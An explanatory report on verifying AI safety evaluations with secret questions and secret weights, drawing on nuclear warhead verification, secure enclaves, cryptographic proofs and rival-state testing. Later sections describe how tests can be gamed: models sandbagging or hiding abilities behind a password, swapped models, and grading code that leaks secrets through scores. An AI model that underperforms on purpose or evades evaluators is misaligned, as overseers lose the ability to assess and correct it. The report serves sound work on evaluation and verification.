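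One computer simulation used a fake in which lead replaced the tungsten in an unclassified test object. The test was set so that 5 percent of genuine objects would fail and need retesting. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed the fake less than 1 percent of the time. However, high-energy neutrons don't distinguish some isotopes well, so a fake made with the wrong isotopes of uranium or plutonium could be harder to catch. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) proposed adding a second source with slower neutrons. In a simulation, this method distinguished a sphere with 93.7 percent plutonium-239 from one with 81.2 percent.

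### The laboratory test

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried the method with real neutrons. They used 2-inch cubes of aluminum and steel under an aluminum cover in place of a warhead, with seven bubble detectors behind the cubes. They added up ten exposures for each arrangement, with an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

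When the cubes matched the reference, the totals varied randomly around the expected number. The experimenters then tested four fakes. They clearly detected three, one with the pattern swapped from left to right, one with a steel cube added, and one with a steel cube removed. The result for the fourth, which had aluminum in place of one steel cube, was borderline. A genuine item would give a result that unusual about once in 77 tests, so an inspector would want to repeat the measurement before accusing anyone of cheating.

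In the experiment, the detectors differed in sensitivity by about 3.7 percent, or 44 bubbles, which is more than the random variation of about 35 bubbles. Philippe and colleagues had to correct for this difference and for bubbles hidden behind others in the photographs they used for counting. They measured from one direction, at one neutron energy, and without any nuclear material, so the test supports the principle but doesn't show that the method would catch a well-made fake warhead.

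### Where the method can leak

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia reviewed the proposal. They liked letting the inspector choose at the last minute, but found that the rest of the proposal depends on a trusted reference warhead. Without one, the host could present only empty containers, which would all be identical. The reference warhead also has to be present at every inspection, and somebody has to guard it between inspections.

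Their more serious objection is that the protection works only when the test succeeds. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would contain only the preloads, and the inspector would see the complete negative of the warhead. Placing the item slightly off center would make its edges visible. Even errors too small to notice in one measurement could combine into a picture over many inspections. Inspectors would also like to see the equipment reject a known fake, but a failed test exposes the preloads.

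Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector can tell if something is wrong but not where. Glaser and Goldston would let the host check the detectors first. To keep the host from changing the results, the inspector would photograph the detectors before this check, without looking at them, and leave the film undeveloped. If the host found no problem and released the detectors, the inspector would develop the film and compare the pictures with the detectors.

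Other researchers have developed alternative methods that also protect the secret physically. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the experimenters put an extra piece of material with a secret composition in the neutron beam. The inspector can work out only the combined contents of the item and the extra material, which sets an upper limit on what the item contains. Scientists are still researching such methods and have not settled on a best procedure.

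All these methods protect the host's secret, but both sides know the inspector's question, such as whether an item contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium or matches a reference. The inspector hides at most a choice, such as which detectors to use with which item, and only until the measurement begins. The host needs to know the question because it has to certify the equipment and, in the zero-knowledge method, calculate every preload from the measurement it expects. NNSA could not tell Anthropic in advance what it would ask, because its questions about nuclear weapons were secret.

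## Running secret questions on a secret model inside sealed hardware

A classified AI test has to protect both the developer's model weights and the testers' questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the usual arrangements for outside testing do not protect both sides, and protect the testers' secrets worst.

Secure enclaves might protect both the questions and the model. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read its contents. Like an information barrier around plutonium, it takes in secret data and releases only an agreed answer, but an enclave's data can come from two parties who distrust each other.

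### The procedure

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the idea with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They write a short program that compares two numbers and reports only whose is larger. After checking that an enclave is running exactly this program, each sends in a balance. In an AI test, the weights and the questions take the place of the balances:

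1. The two sides agree on a program that puts the questions to the model, grades the replies and reports one result, such as a total score.
2. One side starts an enclave, usually on a rented server, and loads the program. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both sides request an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about exactly which program it is running.
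4. If the attestation is correct, the developer encrypts the weights and the inspector encrypts the questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test and sends the agreed result to whoever is entitled to it.
6. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

The attestation depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip signs statements with them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The signed statement includes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each side can build the program from its source code on its own computer, calculate the hash and compare it with the one in the signed statement.

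Each side also sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new. Waving at the camera in Sarov had the same purpose.

The program may contain secrets, since the code that runs a commercial model reveals how its developer designed it. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as multiplying tables of numbers, and none that could send data out of the enclave.

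NNSA and Anthropic could test their nuclear classifier in the same way, with NNSA's secret questions in place of synthetic prompts.

### The pilot with a public model

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the experiment. GPT-2, an old model whose weights are public, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on a Microsoft cloud server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip with this kind of protection. OpenMined's program PySyft handled the approvals and transfers.

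The participants wrote, approved and ran the test on a joint call in 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. They spent the rest agreeing on what the computer should do. Some asked for a simpler sign that everything was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser.

The pilot showed that two organizations could complete the procedure, but it protected no real secrets. The researcher could see the model's design, and five questions are too few to measure anything. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the central goal, protecting both organizations' real secrets, had not yet been achieved.

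### The test of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27 that Google DeepMind had reached that goal with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. In the first test, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that nobody had shown to a model, and their subjects included cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

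The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a server with an Intel processor and one H100. Data in an enclave is supposed to stay secret unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, but here the cloud company was also Gemini's developer. Google's services signed and checked the attestation. Its engineers also found it too much work to rebuild Gemini from open-source parts, so AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts. AVERI knew that hidden code could in principle copy the prompts out without Intel's help, and accepted that risk.

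Google could remove some of this dependence. NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment*, which Google commissioned in 2025, covers a version of the same cloud system that works with an independent attestation service run by Intel. But an outside service can only confirm which code is running, so the inspector still needs to know what that code does.

Trask and colleagues do not report how Gemini scored, so their paper is evidence about the method but not the model. NIST, CAISI's parent body, may use the method next, since it has an agreement with OpenMined to run evaluations with PySyft. Neither NIST nor OpenMined has announced a test with classified questions.

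### What sealing costs

Early enclaves were slow because they worked only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics chips that normally run language models. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a complete system on Amazon's enclaves and used it to run 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The model produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and the compressed version answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version.

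The reported figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the paper's own prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics chip.

Graphics chips with built-in enclaves have removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that sealing slowed models by 1 to 3 percent if engineers set up the software well, and by 30 to 40 percent if they didn't. The chips calculate at full speed, and the delay comes from encrypting the traffic between them. A model with 229 billion weights slowed by about 1.5 percent on four chips. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security worked.

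An enclave can also let inspectors look inside a model without taking a copy of it. Pour Demain, a policy institute in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight sealed chips with a tool that records the model's internal signals. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company supplied the platform, report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that sealing slowed the work by about a third. Most of the delay occurred because the tool makes the processor send instructions to the graphics chips one at a time, and each has to be encrypted. The extra time matters little for a test that lasts a few hours.

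### Proofs in place of sealed chips

Cryptography can be used to check a test result without trusting any chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, which ties it to a particular set of weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave a particular reply to a particular question. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combined such proofs into certificates that a model with private weights had reached a stated score.

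The proofs used to be impractical for language models, but they have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for the small GPT-2 models on ordinary processors. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a newer system and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic built. The systems ran on different hardware and processed texts of different lengths, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

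| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, on ordinary processors | GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion weights | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which it uses 16 billion per token | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches |

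At Sable's speed, proving 100 exam replies of 4,096 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one graphics chip. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model takes, but an inspector who tests a model a few times a year could accept the delay. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents per reply, or $6.40 for the exam.

The proofs have a more basic limitation for classified tests, because whoever produces one needs both the weights and the question in readable form. A proof can stop a developer from lying about a result, but the developer has to see the questions to produce it. The inspector could produce the proof instead, but would then need the weights.

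Some of them also fail to hide the weights. Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI* lets a customer check a reply in 12 milliseconds, but it must reveal some of the weights.

Sable also bases its proof on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds slightly differently on different machines. This version would choose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time, so the inspector would be examining a close approximation of the model that customers use.

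### Hashed answer keys

A simpler idea is to let developers run the exam themselves but hide the correct answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes that experts write questions, calculate a hash of each correct answer, and publish the questions with the hashes. A developer then hashes its model's answer and checks whether it matches the published hash. Calculating a hash is easy, but nobody can work backwards from it to the answer. To catch mistakes without showing anyone the answers, the organizer keeps only questions for which several experts independently produced the same hash.

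Guessing defeats this protection when there are few plausible answers. For a yes-or-no question, an attacker hashes both words and sees which matches. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hashing method that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. A list of 10,000 chemicals would then take a week on one core, but only ten minutes on 1,000 rented ones. Many details of a weapon are numbers with three significant digits. If the attacker knows the order of magnitude of such a number, there are only 900 possibilities, which one core could try in 15 hours.

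A language model makes guessing even easier, because it can rank the most likely answers first. A model that gives the right answer once in 100 attempts would fail the exam, but its owner could find the answer by hashing all 100 attempts.

Hashed answer keys also can't stop a developer from lying about its score, and they fail if an answer differs from the expected one by a single letter. They suit NNSA's tests particularly badly because the questions would be public and every match would confirm a guess about a weapon.

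### How much a score gives away

Suppose that an inspector puts 100 secret questions to a model. If the test runs on the developer's servers and the developer can read the prompts, it learns the questions outright, and it hardly matters how little the score reveals. An enclave closes that channel, so the result becomes the main way for information about the exam to reach the developer. The log₂ N limit applies to each result, and repeated tests add up:

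| What the developer receives | Most it can carry per run | After 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 20 bits |
| One of five grades | 2.3 bits | 46 bits |
| Total score from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits | 133 bits |
| A mark for every question | 100 bits | 2,000 bits |

These are upper limits. If the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its total will usually be close to 50, so the total conveys only about 4.4 bits.

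A developer can still learn a lot about the questions by choosing which models to submit. If its model answers 62 questions correctly, and a copy retrained to forget uranium enrichment answers only 51, then about 11 of those 62 probably depended on enrichment. By repeating this with 20 subjects, the developer could roughly infer what the specialists consider important without seeing a question.

If the questions are public and only the answers are secret, the developer can do better. Bricman points out that it could change one answer at a time, and if the total falls, the old answer was right. With 100 questions, an initial run and 100 more would reveal whether each answer was right. Changing several answers at once would take fewer runs, but guaranteeing the full result would still take at least 16, because it requires 100 bits of information and 15 totals carry at most 99.9.

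The inspector's best protection is to limit the number of runs. An enclave that erases everything can't count earlier tests, but it needs the inspector's questions for each run, so the inspector can refuse to send them again. Replacing some of the questions each time would also help, by making two scores harder to compare.

A narrow result protects the developer too. The inspector might hide instructions in the grading program that send out pieces of the weights disguised as scores. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each contains 16 trillion bits, so stealing it through total scores would take about 2.4 trillion runs. If the grading program could send out long free-text replies, the developer would have to check the program much more carefully.

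### Is the tested model the one people use?

A developer could submit a harmless model for testing and sell a different one, but comparing hashes of the weights can expose the swap. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues designed, the first enclave publishes a signed record containing the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. Customers later use the model through a second enclave, which loads the weights only if their hash matches the record. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the test.

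The second enclave is essential. If the model ran on ordinary servers, the developer would calculate the hash and could report the expected number.

A matching hash shows that the weights are identical, but a model's behavior also depends on the instructions the developer adds to each prompt, the filters around the model, and the tools it can use. The developer might also load a small set of extra weights, such as a low-rank adapter, without changing the main file. The attestation would have to cover all of these. Even then, it would not show what the developer runs for customers on other machines, or whether the test was good.

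A mismatch doesn't prove cheating either. Developers often change a model slightly between testing and release, and changing one weight changes the whole hash. Government testers also frequently ask for a version without safeguards, whose weights may differ from the public model's because the developer trained it differently. The hash would show that the two models differ, but not how closely they are related. Schnabl and colleagues solved a similar problem for compressed models by doing the compression inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the compressed file came from the original. For a retrained model, the enclave would have to do the retraining.

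*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to check a commercial service's replies without enclaves. The provider commits in advance to its weights, hidden instructions and settings, then proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation behind each reply. Under the check's default settings, the provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply without failing. Stricter settings need more computation, and the full method took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

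### How the seal can fail

Someone with physical access to the machine can attack it in ways a remote hacker cannot, such as tapping the connections between chips or giving the processor false information about its own memory. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend toward enclaves that run with very little delay but give up resistance to physical attacks. Whoever houses the server therefore has an advantage, as the host does when it stores the measuring equipment between warhead inspections.

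Side channels can leak secrets without anyone breaking the encryption. Suppose the model writes 100 tokens per second, a refusal takes 20 tokens and a full answer takes 2,000. The machine would then be busy for 0.2 seconds when the model refuses and 20 seconds when it answers. A developer that could watch the machine's power use might work out which questions the model refused, even if the program reports only a total. The inspector could prevent this by making every reply take equally long, though this would slow the test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that when a large model runs on many chips, the timing of messages between the chips could also reveal the developer's design.

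Everyone has to trust the chip maker. If it lost its signing keys or misused them, someone could forge an attestation for an unprotected machine. Some of the processor's lowest-level software is also secret, so neither side can inspect it. Trask, Messing and colleagues are somewhat reassured that every customer gets the same version, because this makes it hard to target one customer with a trapdoor.

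The two sides could repeat the test on enclaves from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. If three makers' enclaves each have an independent 5 percent chance of being broken, there is about a 0.01 percent chance that all three are broken, which would be necessary to forge a unanimous result. There is about a 14 percent chance that at least one is broken, which would be enough to steal the secrets.

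Classified questions also raise a legal problem. Under the government's March 2026 notice on classified information, an enclave on a commercial cloud would need approval no matter how good its encryption was. NNSA could avoid this problem by using enclaves inside the Top Secret cloud where it tested Claude. Those enclaves would also protect Anthropic's weights from NNSA's and Amazon's staff.

### Grading without a reader

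A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but an explanation of how to build something is harder to judge. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted the replies and graded them by reading them, so more than a score left the enclave. This is acceptable if the developer doesn't mind the inspector reading what its model writes. In a nuclear test, the replies might be Restricted Data, which specialists would have to read on a classified system. A fixed exam also prevents specialists from asking follow-up questions, which NNSA's red teamers presumably do.

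If the replies have to stay sealed, a second model inside the enclave can grade them. MLCommons warns that automatic grading of subjective criteria adds noise to its benchmark results. The noise matters most when dangerous replies are rare. Suppose the grading model misjudges 5 percent of dangerous replies and 5 percent of safe ones, and 2 of 100 replies are dangerous. On average, it would flag about 7 replies as dangerous. It would flag about 5 for a model that gave no dangerous replies, and because of random variation, a single exam could not distinguish the two models.

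To use a grading model, the inspector would also have to put the answer key into the enclave along with the questions, so a breach would expose the actual weapons information. Human graders can keep the key themselves, outside the enclave.

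## What changes when the tester and the developer belong to rival states

Sealed hardware matters most when neither side can trust the other's staff. The American arrangements went ahead largely without it because the tester and the developer were subject to the same laws. The table compares these arrangements and includes Los Alamos, although there is no public evidence that anyone tested o3 there for dangerous knowledge.

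| Arrangement | Where the model ran | Who saw the questions | What came back to the developer | What enforced the promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic | A Top Secret Amazon cloud | NNSA's cleared staff | High-level metrics and guidance, later the risk indicators | An unpublished agreement and secrecy law |
| Los Alamos and OpenAI | A government supercomputer | Weapons laboratory scientists, perhaps some cleared OpenAI researchers | Nothing publicly known | An unpublished agreement and a review of uses |
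| CAISI and several developers | Apparently the developer's servers in Anthropic's case, with classified sites also possible | Government testers, and possibly the developer | Working attacks on safeguards | Voluntary, unpublished agreements |
| NSA's hacking benchmark | High-security environments whose owner is not public | Presumably NSA and its partner agencies | Assessments, where officials think it appropriate | Confidentiality conditions, with no right to sue under the order itself |

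### What rival states lack

An NNSA employee who sold Claude's weights would risk prosecution, and Anthropic could sue if the government broke a contract. Anthropic got a hearing when the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, although it has so far lost. But no court could make a rival government delete a stolen model. The injured state could leave the agreement or retaliate, but neither would make the model secret again. A state that has built too many missiles can destroy the surplus, but nobody can prove that every copy of a file has been deleted.

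Clearances don't carry over either, because a person's loyalty to one government is exactly what would worry the other.

The American parties also wanted to protect each other's secrets. NNSA did not want foreigners to get Claude's weights, and Anthropic had no use for a warhead design. A rival state would gain from copying the developer's weights or reading the tester's questions. Rivals may still agree that terrorists should not get a bomb with a chatbot's help, which gives them a reason to hold a test but not to protect the secrets they learn from it.

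### Four places to run the test

Suppose State A, a nuclear power, wants to know whether a model from State B would help a terrorist group design a nuclear weapon. State A has secret questions and answers. The developer in State B sells access to the model but keeps the weights to itself.

If the developer published the weights, State A could download them and test the model on its own computers without revealing its questions to State B. American testers can already do this with Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, but Chinese testers can't do it with Claude. The United States therefore has less to gain from a reciprocal agreement, at least until Chinese developers start keeping their best models private.

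Testing the model at State A's own laboratory would keep the questions secret. State A's specialists could also ask follow-up questions, retrain the model to stop it refusing, and examine its internal signals. But State B would lose control of the model's weights. Sealed chips would offer weak protection, since State A's engineers could spend months attacking a machine in their own building. State A could falsely announce that the model had failed in order to keep a competitor off the market, and State B could not dispute the verdict without seeing the questions. State B's easiest way to cheat would be to send a weaker model than the one it sells.

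If the test ran in State B's data center, the weights would stay there, but the questions would pass through State B's machines, where its weapon designers could read them. State A could hide each real question among nine decoys, so that a random guess would find the real one one time in ten. But experts could discard the implausible decoys, and State A would need its scarce weapon designers to write plausible ones. State B could also switch to a weaker model during the visit, or secretly put a filter in front of the real one. State A's inspectors might try to learn how the data center works, or hide instructions in the grading program that leak secrets.

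*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a site that State A (the tester) and State B (the developer) would both build, maintain and guard, but whose data neither could read. State B's data centers would produce cryptographic commitments to the weights and code they run. State B would then send the weights and code themselves to the joint site, where software would check them against the commitments, run State A's secret tests and release only the result. Both states would inspect the hardware beforehand and monitor it continuously.

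The joint site holds both sides' secrets, so if only one side knows of a flaw in the site, it could get all the other's secrets. The chips are the hardest part to trust. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Dismantling a random sample can catch chips that somebody altered later, but a trapdoor in the original design would be in every copy, and inspectors might not recognize it.

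The states could jointly manufacture older, simpler chips instead. Harack and colleagues suggest this for monitoring devices, but it might also work for a small exam, which can run on slow machines. At two tokens per second, 100 replies of 4,000 tokens each would take a little over two days. A large model would still need many such chips to hold its weights.

State B could cheat at the joint site by committing to a harmless model and running a different one in an undeclared data center. State A could hide an attack in its test code, which State B can't fully read. Harack and colleagues recommend developing "meta-evaluations", techniques for showing that a secret test does what its owner says and nothing else. The host government could also seize the building, so the machines would need to erase their memory if anyone cut the power or broke in, as the plutonium-measuring machine at Sarov was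 designed to do.

Finally, a neutral country or an international agency could run the test. If its staff handled both secrets in readable form, each state would worry that the other might recruit one of them. The staff would also need enough weapons knowledge to grade the replies, and State A could hardly give that knowledge to citizens of countries without nuclear weapons. The IAEA avoided this problem in the Trilateral Initiative because its inspectors would have seen only a yes-or-no result. It is safer for a third party to guard sealed machines and check their attestations without reading anything inside.

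No existing body has that job. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of public testing institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. China is not a member. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body.

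### Why nuclear questions are the hardest

A hacking test can use a temporary simulated network, and if the rival copies the test, the testers can build another. Organizations can also repair many of the software flaws that a leaked test reveals. But a leaked question about a warhead stays useful to the rival for decades, because the physics doesn't change.

The damage from a leak depends on what State B already knows. An experienced nuclear power would learn little about building a bomb from questions about crude designs, though it might learn what State A's specialists worry about. A state without nuclear weapons could learn which problems to work on, and State A might breach the Nonproliferation Treaty by showing it the questions. Even if both states are nuclear powers, the questions could leak from the AI company to others, because its engineers may have no experience guarding weapons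 secrets.

An honest result can also spread knowledge. Suppose the only message to leave the site is that State B's model gives serious help with weapon design. State B's scientists, who can still question the model as often as they like, now know that experienced designers found some of its answers correct. If they also received separate grades for each subject, they would know where to look. In the United States, secrecy law would deter Anthropic's staff from searching for those answers, but State B's government might order its scientists to do so.

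### Getting a model to show what it can do

A test can also miss what a model knows. Elicitation is the effort needed to bring out what it can do. Testers reword questions, give the model tools such as a calculator, ask it many times, remove its refusals, or train it further on similar tasks. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in *n* attempts is

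1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 percent after one attempt, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300. An exam that allows one attempt per question would therefore make this model look almost ignorant. A terrorist group might not recognize the right answer among 300, but a group with a competent physicist would be more likely to.

An inspector who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or failed because of a software fault. NNSA's specialists could presumably read the replies and try again. In a sealed test, the program could at least report refusals separately and repeat each question automatically.

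State B has a good reason to resist more detailed test results. Sending out the model's weights would take trillions of exam scores, but an encryption key is often only 256 bits long. If State A had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights, and its grading program could reach the key, the program could hide the key in the exam results. This would take three runs of a 100-question exam if the results included a mark for each question, 39 runs if they gave only a total score from 0 to 100, and 256 runs if they gave only a pass or fail.

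### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. State B might train it to do so, or the model might do so without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that a model may "play dumb" in an outside audit and show dangerous abilities later, when it runs with fewer restrictions. If the model does this on its own, it deceives State B as well, and both states have an interest in finding out.

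*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure devices attached to AI chips, points out that secret questions give some protection. But State B knows that the test is about nuclear weapons, so even without the exact questions it could train the model to perform poorly on the whole subject unless the user enters a password.

Crude sandbagging is easy to spot. A model that guesses on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each will average 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A score of 10 would be more than three standard deviations below that average, which suggests that the model identified right answers and avoided them. A model that sandbagged more carefully would match the performance of a weaker model doing its best, and the total score alone would not reveal the difference.

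*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise that shows how much access investigators may want. A red team trained five models, some to sandbag, or underperform, under certain conditions and others to serve as decoys, which kept their abilities but were meant to confuse the investigators. The investigators could compare the models with a weaker one they knew to be honest. Depending on the phase of the exercise, they could also question the models, look inside them or train them further. An inspector who receives a single number from a sealed machine can do none of this unless the program does it automatically.

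Retraining the model inside the enclave might unlock hidden abilities, but if State A trains it on correct nuclear answers and its score rises, the training may have either revealed knowledge the model already had or supplied new knowledge. State A could reduce this ambiguity by training on some subjects and testing on others. The retrained copy would also contain State A's secrets, so both sides would need to be sure the enclave had destroyed it. Harack and colleagues add that developers may learn to build models that are extremely hard to fine-tune. This would help keep published models safe but prevent inspectors from using fine-tuning to uncover hidden abilities.

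### Testing something less secret

State A could use public questions, as OpenAI did in its own nuclear exams. Everyone can check the grading, and no secrets leak. But State B can train the model to fail those questions, and the questions don't cover the steps that remain secret.

The two states could instead write the questions together and keep them from the developer. Two nuclear powers might do this by choosing problems that both have already solved, but proposing a problem reveals that a state considers it important, so they would probably settle on questions close to the open literature. State B's government would also know all the questions and could pass them to the developer.

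Testers could avoid asking about weapons by using stand-in subjects that require related skills, such as reactor physics, industrial explosives or precision machining. A model that does badly in all of them is unlikely to be much help with a warhead, unless it is deliberately underperforming. A high score is harder to interpret, because the developer may have removed weapons material from the training data, and the model could then do well on reactor physics but still be poor at weapons design. State A could screen models with stand-in subjects and use its secret questions only on those that do well, which would expose the questions less often.

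Other proposals would check the computing power used to train a model instead of what the model knows. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training. No one would have to reveal test questions or model weights, because inspectors can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, together do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and would reach a limit of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

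A count of the computing used in training does not show whether the training data included weapon physics. Better methods may also let developers get the same abilities from less computing, and a developer can fine-tune a finished model on weapons material with very little computing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists certified model evaluations as a separate goal, alongside tracking chips and detecting large training runs.

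Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one way to detect forbidden training. He used a coil outside a graphics chip to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into it, and taught a program what permitted work looked like. The chip's operator could declare idling and inference (running a finished model), but not training. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

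It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The method also needs a trustworthy reference recording, much as template measurements need a genuine warhead. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making the recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a problem.

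Researchers disagree about which activity to check first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing support for confirming only that chips are running permitted models, which could back up a worldwide pause in training. She argues against putting most of the effort into this method. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder but would let some training continue. Neither method resolves State A's question, because somebody still has to decide which models to permit.

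### How ready the tools are

The main studies agree that verification has to protect both sides' secrets, but they differ on how soon that will be possible. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules about data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think states could use the sealed features of existing chips relatively soon, and might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. They advise states to keep parts of their test suites secret, and warn that running tests on the machines used for training makes it easier for the developer's side to extract the questions.

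Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more cautious about hardware in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers. They describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that cheaters could get around the first three layers, which are technical, until researchers make substantial progress on unsolved problems, including untrusted chip suppliers.

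The two studies also disagree about how far verification can rely on people. Baker and colleagues think that any of the six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that the three involving people are closest to ready, though their effectiveness is unclear. Harack and colleagues consider such methods too unreliable to support an agreement alone. In the nuclear case, one advantage of a whistleblower over a machine is that an engineer could report that State B had swapped the model without revealing the weights or the test questions, provided that State B couldn't identify and punish the engineer.

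In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often replace them. Such access works better for counting chips than for running a secret test. More inspectors in State B's data center might catch a swapped machine, but they would also see more of State B's technology, and they could not stop State B from reading the test questions.

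Even perfect verification would show only that State B had followed the agreed rule. As Baker and colleagues note, states can confirm that a model scored below a limit without knowing whether that limit prevents the harm. For nuclear weapons, State A might know where to set the limit but be unable to explain why.

### Trials and talks between governments

There is no public record of a state testing a rival's closed model with the rival's cooperation. The closest case is from 2026, when Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran private prompts on Google's Gemini inside an enclave. But Singapore is not an American rival, and the prompts concerned harmful content in Singapore rather than nuclear weapons. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could not rebuild the exact system software that ran in the enclave. A friendly institute might accept this, but a rival state would have much less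 reason to. Even close allies are moving slowly. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises only that the two countries will explore coordinated evaluations.

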